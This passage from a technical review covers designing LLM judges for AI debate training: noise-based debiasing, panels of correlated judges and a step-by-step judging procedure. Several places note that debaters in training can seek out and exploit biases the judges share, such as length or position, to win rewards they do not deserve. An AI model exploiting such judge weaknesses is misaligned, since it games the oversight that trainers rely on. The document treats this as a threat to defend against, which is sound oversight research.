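The shrinking lowers the sensitivity. Feuer and colleagues credit the noise with mitigating the bias, but their theorem only sets a maximum for the noise, and less noise satisfies the guarantee just as well. The shrinking also reduces score differences that reflect real quality by the same factor. Suppose a judge gives Alice 70% because her speech is longer, when she deserves 45%. Shrinking towards 50% with α = 0.25 turns these scores into 55% and 48.75%. The bias is much smaller, but Alice still wins when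 she should lose. In training, this would give her a smaller undeserved reward, unless the training method rescales rewards to a standard spread and undoes the shrinking.

The researchers tested the procedure with four older judges, including GPT-4o-mini and QwQ-32B, on the 500 questions in Arena-Hard-Auto. They measured sensitivity to formatting and "schematic" bias, the part of a judge's overall score that its scores on individual criteria don't explain. The new rankings correlated with the original ones at 61% to 99%, mostly above 80%. The researchers give the tolerance as 0.5 in most places but 0.05 in their list of settings, so it isn't clear how strict the guarantee was. A high correlation shows only that the procedure largely preserved the original ranking, including any bias in it.

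The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, or any unmeasured bias that is larger than the measured ones. It also assumes that the experimenter has tested enough changes to estimate the sensitivity correctly. It applies to random changes in one item at a time, but a debater in training looks for the changes that work best and can use them in every debate. If a cue moved all 500 scores equally, the total distance would be about 22 times the distance for one item, because distance grows with the square root of the number of scores moved.

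### Panels of different judges

If one judge favours length and another favours confident wording, a vote among several judges might cancel some of their biases. This works only if their mistakes differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is approximately

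$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

On the main dataset, the correlation between judges (φ) was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or estimating each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

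The best single judge scored 71.8% on this dataset and beat the panel on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Panels can still be useful, because an experimenter may not know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% individually, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average.

These were mostly classification tasks, but Kohli found a similar result for pairwise comparisons from RewardBench, where the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open models were worth 3.51 votes on 1,133 RewardBench pairs. Judges still shared errors across different model families, prompt styles and training seeds. An experimenter should therefore choose judges by measuring how often they make the same mistakes, instead of assuming that models from different companies will make different ones.

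A weakness that the judges share is especially harmful in debate training, because a debater can win a majority by exploiting it. The judges should vote before they see each other's verdicts, since Carro and colleagues' judges often deferred to their peers.

### Should the judge see a useful earlier judgement?

Withholding every earlier judgement also withholds good evidence, such as the verdict of an evaluator that has checked sources the judge never saw. Jayarao and colleagues, for example, gave judges reference answers, which are another model's judgement about what a good response looks like. These raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy by about 6 points, but the smallest model's accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 64.0% to 57.1%.

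An experimenter can keep most of this benefit without showing the judge an earlier verdict. The judge first decides from the debate alone, and the experimenter then multiplies the judge's odds by a weight based on the evaluator's past accuracy, so the judge can't defer too much to the earlier verdict. The judge's own verdict can also serve as an independent check.

This arithmetic depends on the evaluator's accuracy, which has to be measured on questions with known answers. It also assumes that the judge and the evaluator make different mistakes, so it would usually be better to leave out the verdict of a similar model that read the same transcript.

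Sometimes the evaluator's reasons are more useful than its verdict. If the evaluator found that Bob invented a quotation, the judge should be told, because that may settle the debate. The experimenter can give the judge the finding and the passage that proves it, but leave out the score. The evaluator's choice of which side to investigate can still bias the judge, so the debaters should have a chance to respond.

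### A procedure for a debate judge

The steps below follow the order in which an experimenter would carry them out:

| Step | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|
| 1. Set the same word limit for both debaters and verify their quotations. | Debate. Word limits stopped Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' critic from winning by length, and Khan and colleagues' judges did worse without the quotation tool. |
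| 2. Remove source labels, earlier scores and decorative formatting. | Grading only. |
| 3. Start a new conversation for each debate and ask for a verdict only after the last speech. | Grading for new conversations. Many debate experiments ask only for a final verdict, but the comparisons with step-by-step verdicts come from studies of people. |
| 4. On hard questions, use a judge that reasons first. | Grading. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, judges that benefited from debate usually did some checking of their own, but this doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. |
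| 5. Judge both orders, twice each, and average the log-odds. | Debate for the size of the order effect. Soumik's comparison of swapping with other remedies covers grading only. |
| 6. Send debates to a person or a stronger judge if the winner depends on the order. | Grading only, in a related form. Feuer and colleagues describe a system called Trust or Escalate, which passes on verdicts when its confidence is low. |
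| 7. Add any informed evaluator's verdict afterwards, by arithmetic. | Neither. The step follows from Bayes' rule. |
| 8. During training, regularly check accuracy on known answers and test the judge with padding and random earlier verdicts. | Debate for tracking accuracy. Grading for tests with padding and random verdicts. |

Removing labels and starting a new conversation require no extra readings of the debate, so there is little reason to skip them. Judging both orders twice takes four readings, and a panel of five judges doing the same would take 20, even though five of Kohli's judges were worth only about two independent votes. A second good judge with different weaknesses is probably worth adding before a fifth judge.

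Training can use a version of step 5 that needs fewer judge calls. If the experimenter chooses the order at random and judges each debate once, neither debater gains from position on average, although individual rewards are noisier. In a training run of 10,000 debates, judging each debate once takes 10,000 calls, and judging a random 500 of them three more times adds 1,500. Judging every debate four times would take 40,000. The repeated judgments of the 500 debates would show whether the judge's position bias was changing as the debaters learned.
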